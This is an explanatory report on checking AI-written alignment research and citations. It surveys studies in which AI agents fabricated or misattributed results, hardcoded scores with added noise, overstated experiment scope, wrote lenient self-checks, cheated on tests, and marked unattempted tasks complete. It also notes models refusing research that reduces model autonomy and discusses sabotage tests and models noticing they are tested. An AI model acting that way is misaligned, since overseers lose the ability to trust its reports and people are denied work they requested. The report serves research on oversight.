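# Checking AI-generated alignment research when the generator can fabricate plausible results

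## What automated alignment research produces and why it must be checked

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In automated alignment research, AI agents do much of this work, from proposing ideas and writing code to running experiments and writing up the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers plan to give such agents a growing share of the research. The plan helps only if someone can tell which results are true.

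Suppose an agent gives its supervisors a paper about a new training method. The agent reports that the method reduces a language model's deceptive answers on a standard test from 30% to 15%. It credits the idea to an earlier study, adds a theorem about why the method works, and concludes that developers should use the method on their next model. Any of this could be false, and no single check covers all of it.

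- The earlier study may not exist, or may contain nothing like what the agent attributes to it. Looking up the citation tests this.
- The figure of 15% may match nothing in the project's files. A checker can trace it back to the run that produced it, or run the original code again, which is called re-execution.
- The experiment behind the figure may be faulty even if the agent copied the figure correctly. Perhaps the model trained on the test questions. Re-execution would repeat the fault. Replication, meaning a test of the same claim with new data or an independently built experiment, can expose it, and so can a hidden test, whose data and answers the agent cannot see.
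- The theorem's proof may have a gap. A proof assistant, software that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from stated rules, will find the gap. It will not notice if the formal statement means something other than the agent's claim in words.
- The conclusion may not follow. The model may deceive less on this test and just as much elsewhere. Here the check is review by people or by other AI models, and then a judgement about how much the paper should count, next to all the others, towards calling a model safe.

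The agent in this example is the generator, and the person, program or model that tests its work is the checker. The research record is everything the project leaves behind: the paper, code, data, execution logs and transcript of the agent's actions. The example is invented but plausible. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that agents running on its Claude models had found training methods that reduced deception and nine other failures in other models.

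### What alignment researchers do

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes alignment as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. He distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether the system tries to accomplish the goal it was given, from value alignment, which is whether it acts on good general principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is new. Because alignment in this sense depends on what the model tries to do, a model that attempts a programming task and fails may still be aligned, while one that passes by tampering with the tests is not.

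Much alignment research looks like ordinary experimental machine learning. Researchers write tests for deception or flattery, train models to do better on them, and examine a network's internal workings. They also build "model organisms", which are models trained to misbehave on purpose, to find out whether their detection methods work. Other parts of the field are closer to philosophy, such as working out what evidence would show that a model has no hidden goal. All of this work is complicated by the fact that a model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested.

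### The plan to automate the work

OpenAI made automating this research a company programme in July 2023 with *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the new team, were responding to a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard training method. That method relies on people supervising the model, and people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are. The team therefore planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast computing power to have it work on aligning superintelligence.

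To trust that first researcher, the team planned to have AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems and to automate the search for bad behaviour and suspicious internals. It also planned to train misaligned models deliberately and see whether its methods detected them. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to date and gave the team four years. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, Leike described a gradual handover in which AI would take on more and more tasks until it did 99% or 99.9% of them.

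OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Leike went to Anthropic, where he leads the Alignment Science team, and both companies kept pursuing the idea.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set targets of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Cawley, 2026, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the intern goal by its own measurements. It uses "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It kept the 2028 date for the full researcher, which it says "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

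According to the same post, by mid-August agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes this as three days of research output, but OpenAI was counting how long the agents ran, which does not show how much of that time produced sound results. People had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI also admits that it does not yet know how to safely reach full, aligned recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems develop their own successors. Pachocki, writing the same day, called automated alignment research urgent and said that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

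In January, Leike (2026) of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". He reported that Claude already wrote almost all of the research code, read most of the transcripts and audited other models for misbehaviour. Anthropic has since published two experiments in which Claude agents looked for alignment methods on their own, and it says it might one day want Claude to align its stronger successors directly. The full report on the later experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), makes the narrower forecast that automation may soon be practical for failures that public benchmarks already measure. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude was significantly helping to build its own successor, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping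 to build the next version* (2026).

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), describes how such plans lead to a chain in which each generation of agents works with people on the research used to decide whether the next generation is safe to deploy. People hand over more of the work each time. Nobody has settled when an agent is ready for this role. Researchers interviewed for Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and of no consensus on what "good enough" would mean.

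### How a wrong number gets into a paper

If the training method in the invented paper does nothing, the true rate of deception is still 30%. The paper's figure of 15% could then have arisen in at least five ways.

Fabrication means reporting data, an experiment, a result or a source that does not exist or that nobody produced as described. For example, an agent whose training job crashed might fill the empty cell in its results table with a plausible number. The term implies nothing about intent, since a language model can write a likely-looking figure where a measurement belongs without anything like a wish to deceive.

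Misattribution means reporting a real number that belongs to a different experiment, metric or run. Suppose the agent tested two models and reported 15% as the score of one, when it was the score of the other, which was more honest to begin with. A checker who only searches the logs for "15%" will find it and wrongly accept the result.

Selective reporting means running many variants and reporting only the favourable ones without saying so. Suppose a method has no effect on how often a model deceives, and the measured deception rate varies by chance from run to run, following a bell curve with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The lowest of 20 runs will average about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, which is about 15% (30 − 1.87 × 8), so reporting only that run makes the method appear to halve deception. The reported number is a real measurement, and rerunning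 that variant with the same random seed may well reproduce it. A checker could detect the selection only from the other 19 runs, which the agent left out.

In an honest error, the agent runs the experiment and reports everything accurately, but its conclusion is wrong. For example, its scoring script might count blank answers as truthful, and the model might have learned in training to leave hard questions blank.

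Sabotage is the deliberate corruption of research by an agent pursuing a hidden aim. An agent that wanted a deceptive successor to pass the test could plant the same scoring bug. The code, data and results would be identical to those of the honest error, and only the transcript, out of everything in the research record, might reveal the difference. The difference still matters a good deal to a checker, because an accidental bug can turn up anywhere, while a saboteur will choose the place where checkers look least.

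Anthropic learned that Claude sometimes took test answers from a remote server and cherry-picked results. It then found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of the roughly 1,600 agent transcripts from its August study.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How easily a checker can catch any of these depends on the kind of task. Bowkis and colleagues use Leike's 2024 distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which he treats as ends of a spectrum. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described fuzzy tasks as ones that "might not have one crisp, correct answer".

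Weak-to-strong supervision supplies a crisp example from alignment. A weak model acts as teacher to a stronger one, standing in for humans who must one day supervise systems smarter than themselves. Researchers then compute the performance gap recovered:

(strong model's score after weak teaching − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − weak teacher's score)

If the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with ideal training, the gap is 20 points. If the strong model reaches 75% under the weak teacher, it has recovered 15 of those points, or 0.75 of the gap. An agent's task is to raise this fraction. Anthropic says in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that it chose this problem for its first experiment because it has a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

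Experts can reasonably disagree about what the 0.75 implies for a human and a superintelligence, because the experiment used two small models in their place.

People answer some questions well even though they are fuzzy by this definition, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The problem is what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is judging how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to whether the next model is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing an objective of its own. They also point out that tasks that look crisp involve many small judgement calls. An agent that automatically probes a model for bad behaviour must choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model does there. Even the 15% figure in the invented paper is crisp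 only after someone has decided which answers count as deceptive.

Leike concedes that alignment research as a whole is a hard fuzzy task, and that Anthropic made little progress on such tasks in 2025 despite aiming much of its oversight research at them. He thinks automation can go ahead anyway, because several areas of alignment research have metrics, and agents can try many ideas, filter the findings, and replicate the most interesting results many times.

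### Whether checking is easier than producing

That optimism rests on a general belief that evaluation is easier than generation. In 2023 Leike told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that this is true of many tasks, "including alignment research". He had said the same of academic research in an earlier talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, explains the idea using computer science, which classifies problems by how hard they are to solve and how hard a solution is to verify. A large sudoku may take hours to fill in, but anyone can check a finished grid in minutes. Most computer scientists believe this gap is enormous for some problems, though nobody has proved it. Science seems similar, since a referee spends a few hours on a paper that took a year to write. If alignment research works this way, a modest number of people could supervise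 a very large number of agents.

The main objection is that checking is easier than producing only for some kinds of claim. A finished sudoku grid contains everything needed to check it, but a research paper usually doesn't. The 15% figure, for example, reports the result of a training run, and the paper would look the same if the run had never happened. The checker needs the logs, or else must repeat the run, which takes about as much work as producing the result did. Claims of absence are even harder to check, because one transcript can show that a model has deceived someone, but no number of transcripts can show that it never will.

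Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, distinguishes empirical from conceptual work. He thinks empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating, though he grants that it is harder to judge than work that aims only to raise a number. For conceptual research, the available method of evaluation is that "humans think about it", which he considers comparatively weak.

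*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, raises a concern about the safety of testing alignment claims. Researchers can test a claim to have made a model more capable by training the model and measuring its performance. The corresponding test of an alignment claim would be to give the model real power and watch whether it abuses that power, and a failure could be catastrophic.

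The output also seems to get worse where the checks are weak. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, argues that current models oversell their work on hard-to-check tasks. He mainly blames how developers grade such tasks in training. He finds that models barely seem to try on the tasks that are hardest to check, which are mostly conceptual work and writing.

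Carlsmith and Leike both think the plan could work despite this. Carlsmith expects automated empirical research to help a great deal in automating the rest of alignment research. Leike replies that people need only check a researcher of about their own level, working in their own field, whose output they can still read. His argument is about the first automated researcher, and it depends heavily on how well people and programs catch false results today.

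### Measuring a checker

We can measure a checker's accuracy by giving it claims already known to be true or false and counting which ones it flags. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound claims | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of faults that the checker flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound claims that it flags, 40 of 900, or about 4.4%.

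Precision depends heavily on how common faults are. If the same checker, with the same recall and false-positive rate, reviews 1,000 claims of which only 10 are false, it flags 8 of the false claims and 44 of the 990 sound ones, and its precision drops to 15%. A reviewer then has to work through more than six flags for each real fault, and may well stop reading them carefully. Precision measured on a test batch with many errors is therefore a poor guide to how the checker will perform on papers that are mostly sound.

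Recall is harder to measure because someone must know about every fault in the batch, including those the checker missed. Researchers can plant the faults themselves, but the measured recall then applies only to the kinds of fault they planted.

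## False results in papers written by AI agents

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents do original research on 15 open scientific problems, then checked whether each paper accurately reported the work behind it. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed that check, and none met all the conditions for successful research.

Ten scientists, mostly current or former staff of US Department of Energy laboratories, supplied the problems. They took papers of their own and proposed follow-ups that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. One problem was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. An agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had no time limit to produce a new paper, which it had to return with the code it had written and the execution logs.

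An open problem has no answer key, so Lee and colleagues graded each submission against a rubric, a long list of specific questions. Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics from the scientists' requirements, and the scientists corrected the drafts. The questions cover three conditions: integrity (the work contains no fabrication or unverifiable claims), completeness (all required files are present), and sufficiency (the research meets the standard the scientist set). The agents knew the rules in advance, including that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry.

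A paper passed a condition only if it passed every question under it. The table gives the integrity results.

| Agent's model | Papers passing integrity, of 15 | Integrity questions passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% |
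| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% |

This rule is strict, since one misreported setting is enough to fail an otherwise honest paper. When Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold to 90% of the questions, the top three agents had 31 passing papers between them instead of 21. The other six still had none, so the strictness of the rule does not explain their zeros. Only one of the 135 papers, by GPT-6 Astra, was both honest and complete, and it fell short of the scientist's standard.

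The most common fault was a mismatch between the paper and its code, found in 90 papers. In 85 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence. This category covers both invented and misattributed numbers, and researchers who trace unsupported numbers find that most are misattributed. In 68 papers, the agent claimed to have finished work it had not done. Only two papers contained blatant fakery, presenting numbers typed into the code as though the code had computed them.

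GPT-6 Astra, the top-ranked model, also produced all these verdicts. It graded every submission four times, and a question counted as passed only if at least three gradings agreed. Repeated grading removes some noise, but it doesn't correct for errors the model consistently misses, and a model that overlooks a certain kind of error while writing a paper may well overlook it again while grading one.

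Lee and colleagues compared the judge with scientists, who read papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without knowing which agent had written each one. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, and with about 80% of the major weaknesses they named that the rubric covered. These results are reassuring about the judge's recall but much less informative about its precision, because the comparison began from the scientists' criticisms. A judge that also flagged plenty of sound work would have done just as well. The scientists also didn't read any papers by GPT-6 Astra. The evidence that most of the papers had serious problems is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 114 or for the size of GPT-6 Astra's lead.

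### Other counts

Early evaluations of research agents rarely checked the work behind the paper. Sakana AI's AI Scientist, released in 2024, was the first system to go from an idea through experiments to a finished paper and an automated review. In 2025 the team submitted three papers by the system's successor to blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. This showed that an AI system could write a paper that reviewers would accept, but not how often the system's results were true. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) raise a general objection to such tests, which is that generating papers is cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances.

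MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of 201 open-ended tasks from machine-learning workshops, reported fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of the tasks given to coding agents, according to Lee and colleagues. This figure includes results that were invalid for reasons other than fabrication, so it is not a fabrication rate.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguished between kinds of fault in AI-written papers in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* They tested three coding agents running on models from early 2026: Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Kimi Code with Moonshot AI's K2.5. Each agent was given a field of computer science and chose its own research questions. It wrote three papers in each of 13 fields, making 117 papers across the three agents. Two of the researchers then reviewed every paper alongside its code, logs and result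 files.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match its files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Fake references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments too small for the claim | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Planned work missing from the run | 21% | 18% | 33% |
| Experiments planned per paper | 5.7 | 10.6 | 13.2 |

Zhang and colleagues classify the top two rows as fabricated results, but both rows are broader than that. A wrong training setting counts as a mismatch, and a real paper cited with the wrong bibliographic details counts as a fake reference. The agents made these errors even though their written guidelines required every number to match the experimental results exactly and every reference to be real.

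Codex has a clean record partly because it attempted very little. It mostly wrote small empirical studies, many of them labelled as pilots, and small experiments are easier to finish and report correctly. One of its papers tested a single frozen model on a single family of small images.

Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a paper that is not yet public, so it cannot look up the answer. The researchers who wrote the paper have spent months on the same question, and they grade the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing credits for each of two questions. One was about how language models' personas are structured and can be controlled, and the other was about detecting when tabular data have drifted from what a model was built to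 handle.

The authors rejected both attempts, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet when Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code, they found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with exciting claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. In one run, a late test seemed to overturn the paper's negative finding, but the agent rechecked its statistics and found that it had made a mistake.

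These papers failed because their conclusions didn't follow from their results. The agents tried a few ideas on small or hand-made datasets, saw them fail, and wrote up the failures as substantive findings. One grader called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few unsuccessful signals that no useful signal exists.

In a narrower audit, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for false claims of having run code. For *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, they had language models solve 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science, then searched the stored responses for statements that a computer had carried out a calculation and returned a result. The search flagged 26 responses, and two experts confirmed fabrication in ten of them. Eight of the ten came from ClimateGPT, a pair of models adapted to climate science, two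 came from the fairly small Qwen-3.6-27B, and none came from a frontier model.

The search looked for particular wording and did not cover the models' reasoning, so it would have missed other cases. As Ran and colleagues say, it shows that the behaviour occurs but not how often. They also found responses of this kind in an earlier benchmark in the same field, where graders had marked them as ordinary calculation errors. The graders looked only at final answers, so they could not tell a fabricated run with a wrong answer from a real calculation that contained a mistake.

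### How a false result arises

The case studies suggest a common sequence, although nobody has measured how often each step occurs. Suppose an agent plans to test its method for reducing deception in five models, but the largest does not fit in the agent's GPU memory. The agent writes a stand-in function that returns a plausible score for that model, so that the rest of the program can run and fill the results table. Hours later, the agent writes the paper, taking the method from its plan, which lists five models, and the results from its table, which has five scores. By then, the only evidence that one score was not measured is a few lines of code.

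False results often start with a plan that is too ambitious for the time spent on it. Kimi Code planned the most experiments per paper but spent the least time on each paper, about four hours compared with thirteen for Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues link its high rate of fabrication to this mismatch. Experiments also fail for technical reasons. Those that use GPUs run into software faults, memory limits and unstable training, and all three agents produced thin evidence more often in fields that needed GPUs.

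Giving agents more computing power or time may not help much. When Zhang and colleagues reran Codex on eight much faster processors, its average review score fell slightly, from 4.50 to 4.26. That is weak evidence about fabrication, since Codex seldom fabricated even before the change. But Lee and colleagues, who set no time limit, also found no sign that an agent was more honest in its longer runs than in its shorter ones.

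Fabrication is easiest to see in a Kimi Code paper on adapting vision models to new data. The code contained fixed benchmark scores and generated each supposed run's results by adding random noise to them. This gave the published figures the scatter readers expect from repeated experiments. The agent wrote no code at all for some of the paper's other analyses, including one of how much the model forgot.

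Agents can also substitute a smaller experiment for the one they report. Claude Code wrote a paper on compilers that reported an evaluation on 87 benchmark programs, but the project's files supported only 20. Someone reading only the paper would have had no reason to doubt the other 67. Zhang and colleagues think that agents may inflate their claims in this way when an experiment yields weak evidence.

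Stronger models make a subtler version of the same mistake. In one problem, Ran and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to calculate how an emission disperses through the air using Turner's coefficients. Its code used a different set, Briggs's, but it reported using Turner's. Ran and colleagues present this as a single illustration, not a measured rate.

It is not settled why write-ups describe the plan when the agent did something else. One plausible reason is that a plan already reads like the methods section of a paper, while the record of what happened is scattered over long logs and several versions of the code. This makes the plan easier to turn into a fluent description.

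### Lenient self-checks and smaller experiments

An agent could catch many of these errors by reviewing its own work carefully. In *Into the Unknown*, whenever an agent stopped, Lee and colleagues restarted it and had it assess its own submission, for up to five rounds. They later read the records of 64 submissions to see what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent had been too lenient with itself, either treating a limited check as proof that the whole task was done or accepting a result despite evidence against it.

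Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings each, but the program that launched the experiments included the variants at only one setting. The agent then wrote a completeness checker that took its list of expected runs from the launcher. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, though four planned runs had never started, and the agent relied on this result in later reviews. A checker built from the original plan would have found the missing runs.

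In 34 of the 64 submissions, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and carried on anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, acknowledged that its method missed a data-efficiency target and did worse than the baseline on all three additional materials, but it wrote the paper around those results instead of returning to the method. This is poor research, but it doesn't mislead readers if the agent reports the shortfall.

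The same distinction matters for reductions in scope. In 21 submissions, without permission, the agent ran fewer experiments than required, made an easier comparison or narrowed the aim. Human researchers often cut down their plans too. The cut becomes a false result when the paper still describes the original scope, as with the 87 compiler benchmarks. A checker can detect this only with access to the plan, the code and the logs.

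The shadow evaluations show that an agent may make little use of criticism even when it gets plenty. In the persona project, the agent set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas but settled on one after five hours. A separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of self-review. The agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues found that these reviews had raised many of the faults that the human graders later considered decisive, but had listed them among numerous minor faults, and the agents gave all the faults similar weight.

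### What is known about intent

Most of these faults could happen without any intent to deceive. Claude Fable 5's checker looks like an ordinary programming mistake. The random scatter in the Kimi Code paper looks worse, but programmers often generate noisy dummy data to test an analysis before the real data arrive. If there was deception, it lay in presenting the dummy data as measurements, and we can't tell from the finished files whether the agent did this knowingly or forgot that the data were fake. Even the transcript might not be enough to tell, because a model's written reasoning is not a complete record of why it acted.

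In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested four models from 2025 directly for sabotage: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

Each model played a research assistant inside a leading AI company. Its tasks included generating training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself and choosing a monitor for a model's behaviour. In some scenarios the assistant was working on itself, which gave it a possible motive to do the job badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the user's messages and the output of the assistant's tools. An automated grader flagged possible sabotage in a few cases. The researchers read a sample of the flagged transcripts and judged every one a false alarm, usually because the model had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice.

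The researchers found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but they saw many open refusals, especially from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. These two models sometimes objected to research that would reduce a model's autonomy. When working without a user, however, they often used a tool to mark tasks as complete that they had not attempted, which would have misled a supervisor who only counted completed tasks.

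The tests cannot rule out a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught, or only after a trigger that the scenarios did not contain. They also depended heavily on the grader. The researchers had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune it on, and any sabotage it missed would probably have gone uncounted. The researchers also could not read GPT-5's full reasoning.

The models may also have suspected that they were being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 27% of cases without extended reasoning and 36% with it, and the early Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 13% and 17%. When asked directly, both could often distinguish the sabotage scenarios from records of real use. This makes the result weaker evidence about real deployments, although mentioning a test doesn't show that a model behaved better because of it. The models are also older than most of those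 in *Into the Unknown*, and the scenarios covered only sabotage, so a model could pass all of them and still report experiments that it never ran.

### Whether newer models do better

Newer models probably do better on integrity checks. *Into the Unknown* provides the best evidence because it tested all nine agents with the same problems, rubric and judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed the integrity check on 6 papers, and its successor GPT-6 Astra passed on 11. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 passed on none, and the later Claude Opus 5.5 passed on 4. Progress was not steady, since Claude Opus 5 passed a smaller share of the integrity questions than Claude Opus 4.8.

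Fifteen papers per agent is also a small sample. If the papers were independent draws, 11 passes out of 15 would be consistent with a true pass rate of about 48% to 89%. The rise from 66.5% of the integrity questions for Claude Fable 5 to 90.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 seems more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's result, because the judge was grading neither itself nor a model from its own developer.

Results from different studies can't be meaningfully compared. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5.4 produced papers that contradicted their files 5% of the time. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol failed the integrity check on 9 of 15 papers (60%) in tests by Lee and colleagues. Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresentation by Claude Opus 4.8, yet it failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown*. Neither contrast is good evidence that a model got worse or that one team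 was careless.

Much of the difference comes from the counting rule. If an agent has a 97% chance of passing each of 20 independent integrity questions about a paper, its chance of passing all 20 is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, so it fails on nearly half its papers. With five questions, it would fail on about 14%. Kirgis and colleagues were looking for experiments or data that an agent had hidden or misrepresented to make its conclusion more compelling, so a harmless discrepancy between the paper and the code would not have counted.

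The tasks differ just as much. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested chose their own questions and could settle for a small pilot study, while those in *Into the Unknown* had to carry out a scientist's plan or admit that they had not. The studies also count different things. Lee and colleagues counted papers, MLR-Bench's 80% is a percentage of tasks, and Ran and colleagues reported ten confirmed responses without estimating a rate.

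Hardly any of this work was alignment research. The closest were the persona project and, among the 117 computer-science papers, a few on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Anthropic's 2.4% figure comes from alignment experiments, but it is the share of transcripts in which an agent tried to cheat, and an agent can write a false paper without cheating. No one has yet measured how often AI-written alignment papers misreport their own experiments.

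## Checking citations

References are among the easiest parts of an AI-written paper to check, because the evidence is in public databases that the AI did not write. A checker needs to determine whether the cited work exists, whether its details (authors, year, journal, identifier) are right, and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Programs are good at the first two checks but much worse at the third, which matters most to someone deciding whether to believe the paper.

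### Looking up a reference

For *GhostCite* (2026), Xu, Qiu and colleagues built an open-source checker and ran it on 56,381 papers published at eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. The program extracts each reference from the PDF and splits it into title, authors, venue and year. It looks for the title among works it has already verified, then in bibliographic databases and Google Scholar, and then on the open web. If it finds nothing, a language model rereads the raw reference in case the program split it wrongly, and the search starts again.

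The program then compares the cited title with the closest one it found. It counts the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other and converts the count into a similarity score between 0 and 1. It flags citations that score below 0.9, so a 60-character title can differ by about six characters and still pass.

Each of these steps can go wrong. PDF extraction garbles titles, and no database covers everything. Authors often rename a preprint when a journal publishes it, so a reference to the old title may match nothing. ICLR (2026) ran a checker on its submissions that flagged real papers when the citing authors had translated the titles into English.

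A failed search is weak evidence that a work doesn't exist. Xu and colleagues' program flagged 2,530 of about 2.2 million citations. Sixteen people spent roughly a month checking these and found that 1,301 were real papers, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid, so the program's precision was 29%. In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started from 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as invented, though its standard of proof was deliberately conservative.

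Recall is much less certain. Xu and colleagues reread 400 citations that the program had passed and found no invalid ones. At 95% confidence, this only shows that fewer than about 0.75% of the passed citations are invalid. Since 0.75% of 2.2 million is over 16,000, the program could have missed many times more invalid citations than it caught.

The databases are also getting less reliable. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that a growing number of these entries are for publications that don't exist. Their checker accepts a title if several papers cite it consistently, so an invented reference could pass once enough authors have copied it.

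Language models were bad at judging whether references were valid when Xu and colleagues tested them. They gave 13 models, mostly from 2025, web search and 100 references, half of them invalid. The average accuracy was 38%, worse than chance. Newer models may well do better, but looking up a reference in a database doesn't rely on a model's judgment.

### Real papers with wrong details

A matching title doesn't verify the rest of the reference. *Testing Our Foundations* describes a reference that had a real title and the correct venue, but every listed author was wrong. Those listed were all prominent in the field, so the reference would have looked fine to most reviewers.

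Models commonly seem to get details wrong when they cite real papers. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it got the journal right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list only 52%. When the list was wrong, the model typically gave the correct first author and made up the others. Some models also attached the wrong identifier to a real title, in one case giving a cardiovascular study the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

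A checker can catch these errors by fetching the record behind the identifier and comparing every field. Better, the agent's software can copy the whole record from the database so that the model never has to write it. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary whose authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed numbers into formatted references. *谁的锅？*, by the Chinese journalists 李 and 梅 (2026), reports that most of the dozen or so references Copilot produced could not be found in public databases. An ordinary script could have used the same numbers to fetch the correct records.

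There is no clear line between a citation with wrong details and an invented one. Nature (2026) reports that a researcher, Cabanac, found a citation resembling a preprint he had posted in 2021. It listed the journal as *Nature*, which had never published the work, and its identifier did not lead to the preprint. One checker might count this citation as invented and another as a real paper with wrong details, which is one reason published rates of invented citations differ.

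### How common invented references are

The best-known figure for invented citations at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, comes from GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software. Fortune (2026) reported the company's claim that it had found hundreds of them in at least 53 papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reanalysed GPTZero's data but reports 100 invented citations, in 53 of the 4,841 accepted papers that the company scanned (1.1%).

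GPTZero's own staff confirmed those cases, and outsiders have little means of testing its tool. *CiteAudit* (2026) points out that many citation checkers are proprietary, so nobody can reproduce their measured performance. But Xu and colleagues, using their own program, found at least one invalid reference in 1.61% of the 2025 papers from their eight conferences, which include NeurIPS. Their category is slightly broader because it includes real works cited with badly wrong details. The two results are close, so probably about 1% to 2% of accepted papers contain an invalid reference that a checker can catch.

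The 17% figure for ICLR 2026 is much less reliable, because the 300 submissions GPTZero scanned were probably not a typical sample. GPTZero reported 50 of them as having a confirmed invented reference. At that rate, about 3,300 of the conference's 19,525 submissions would have contained one, but GPTZero itself expected to find only hundreds. ICLR rejected 779 submissions for rule violations of every kind. Authors withdrew another 5,042, some of which may also have had invented references.

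Zhao and colleagues measured the share of 111 million references, from 2.5 million papers, that matched no known publication. They counted any rise above the level before language models became common as invented references, which gives an estimate of the total but doesn't identify individual cases. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 1.91% on SSRN (mostly social science) and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. They project about 147,000 invented references in these collections for 2025. Most of the increase came from papers with only a few bad references among many good ones, so a checker can't save effort by looking only at papers that seem careless.

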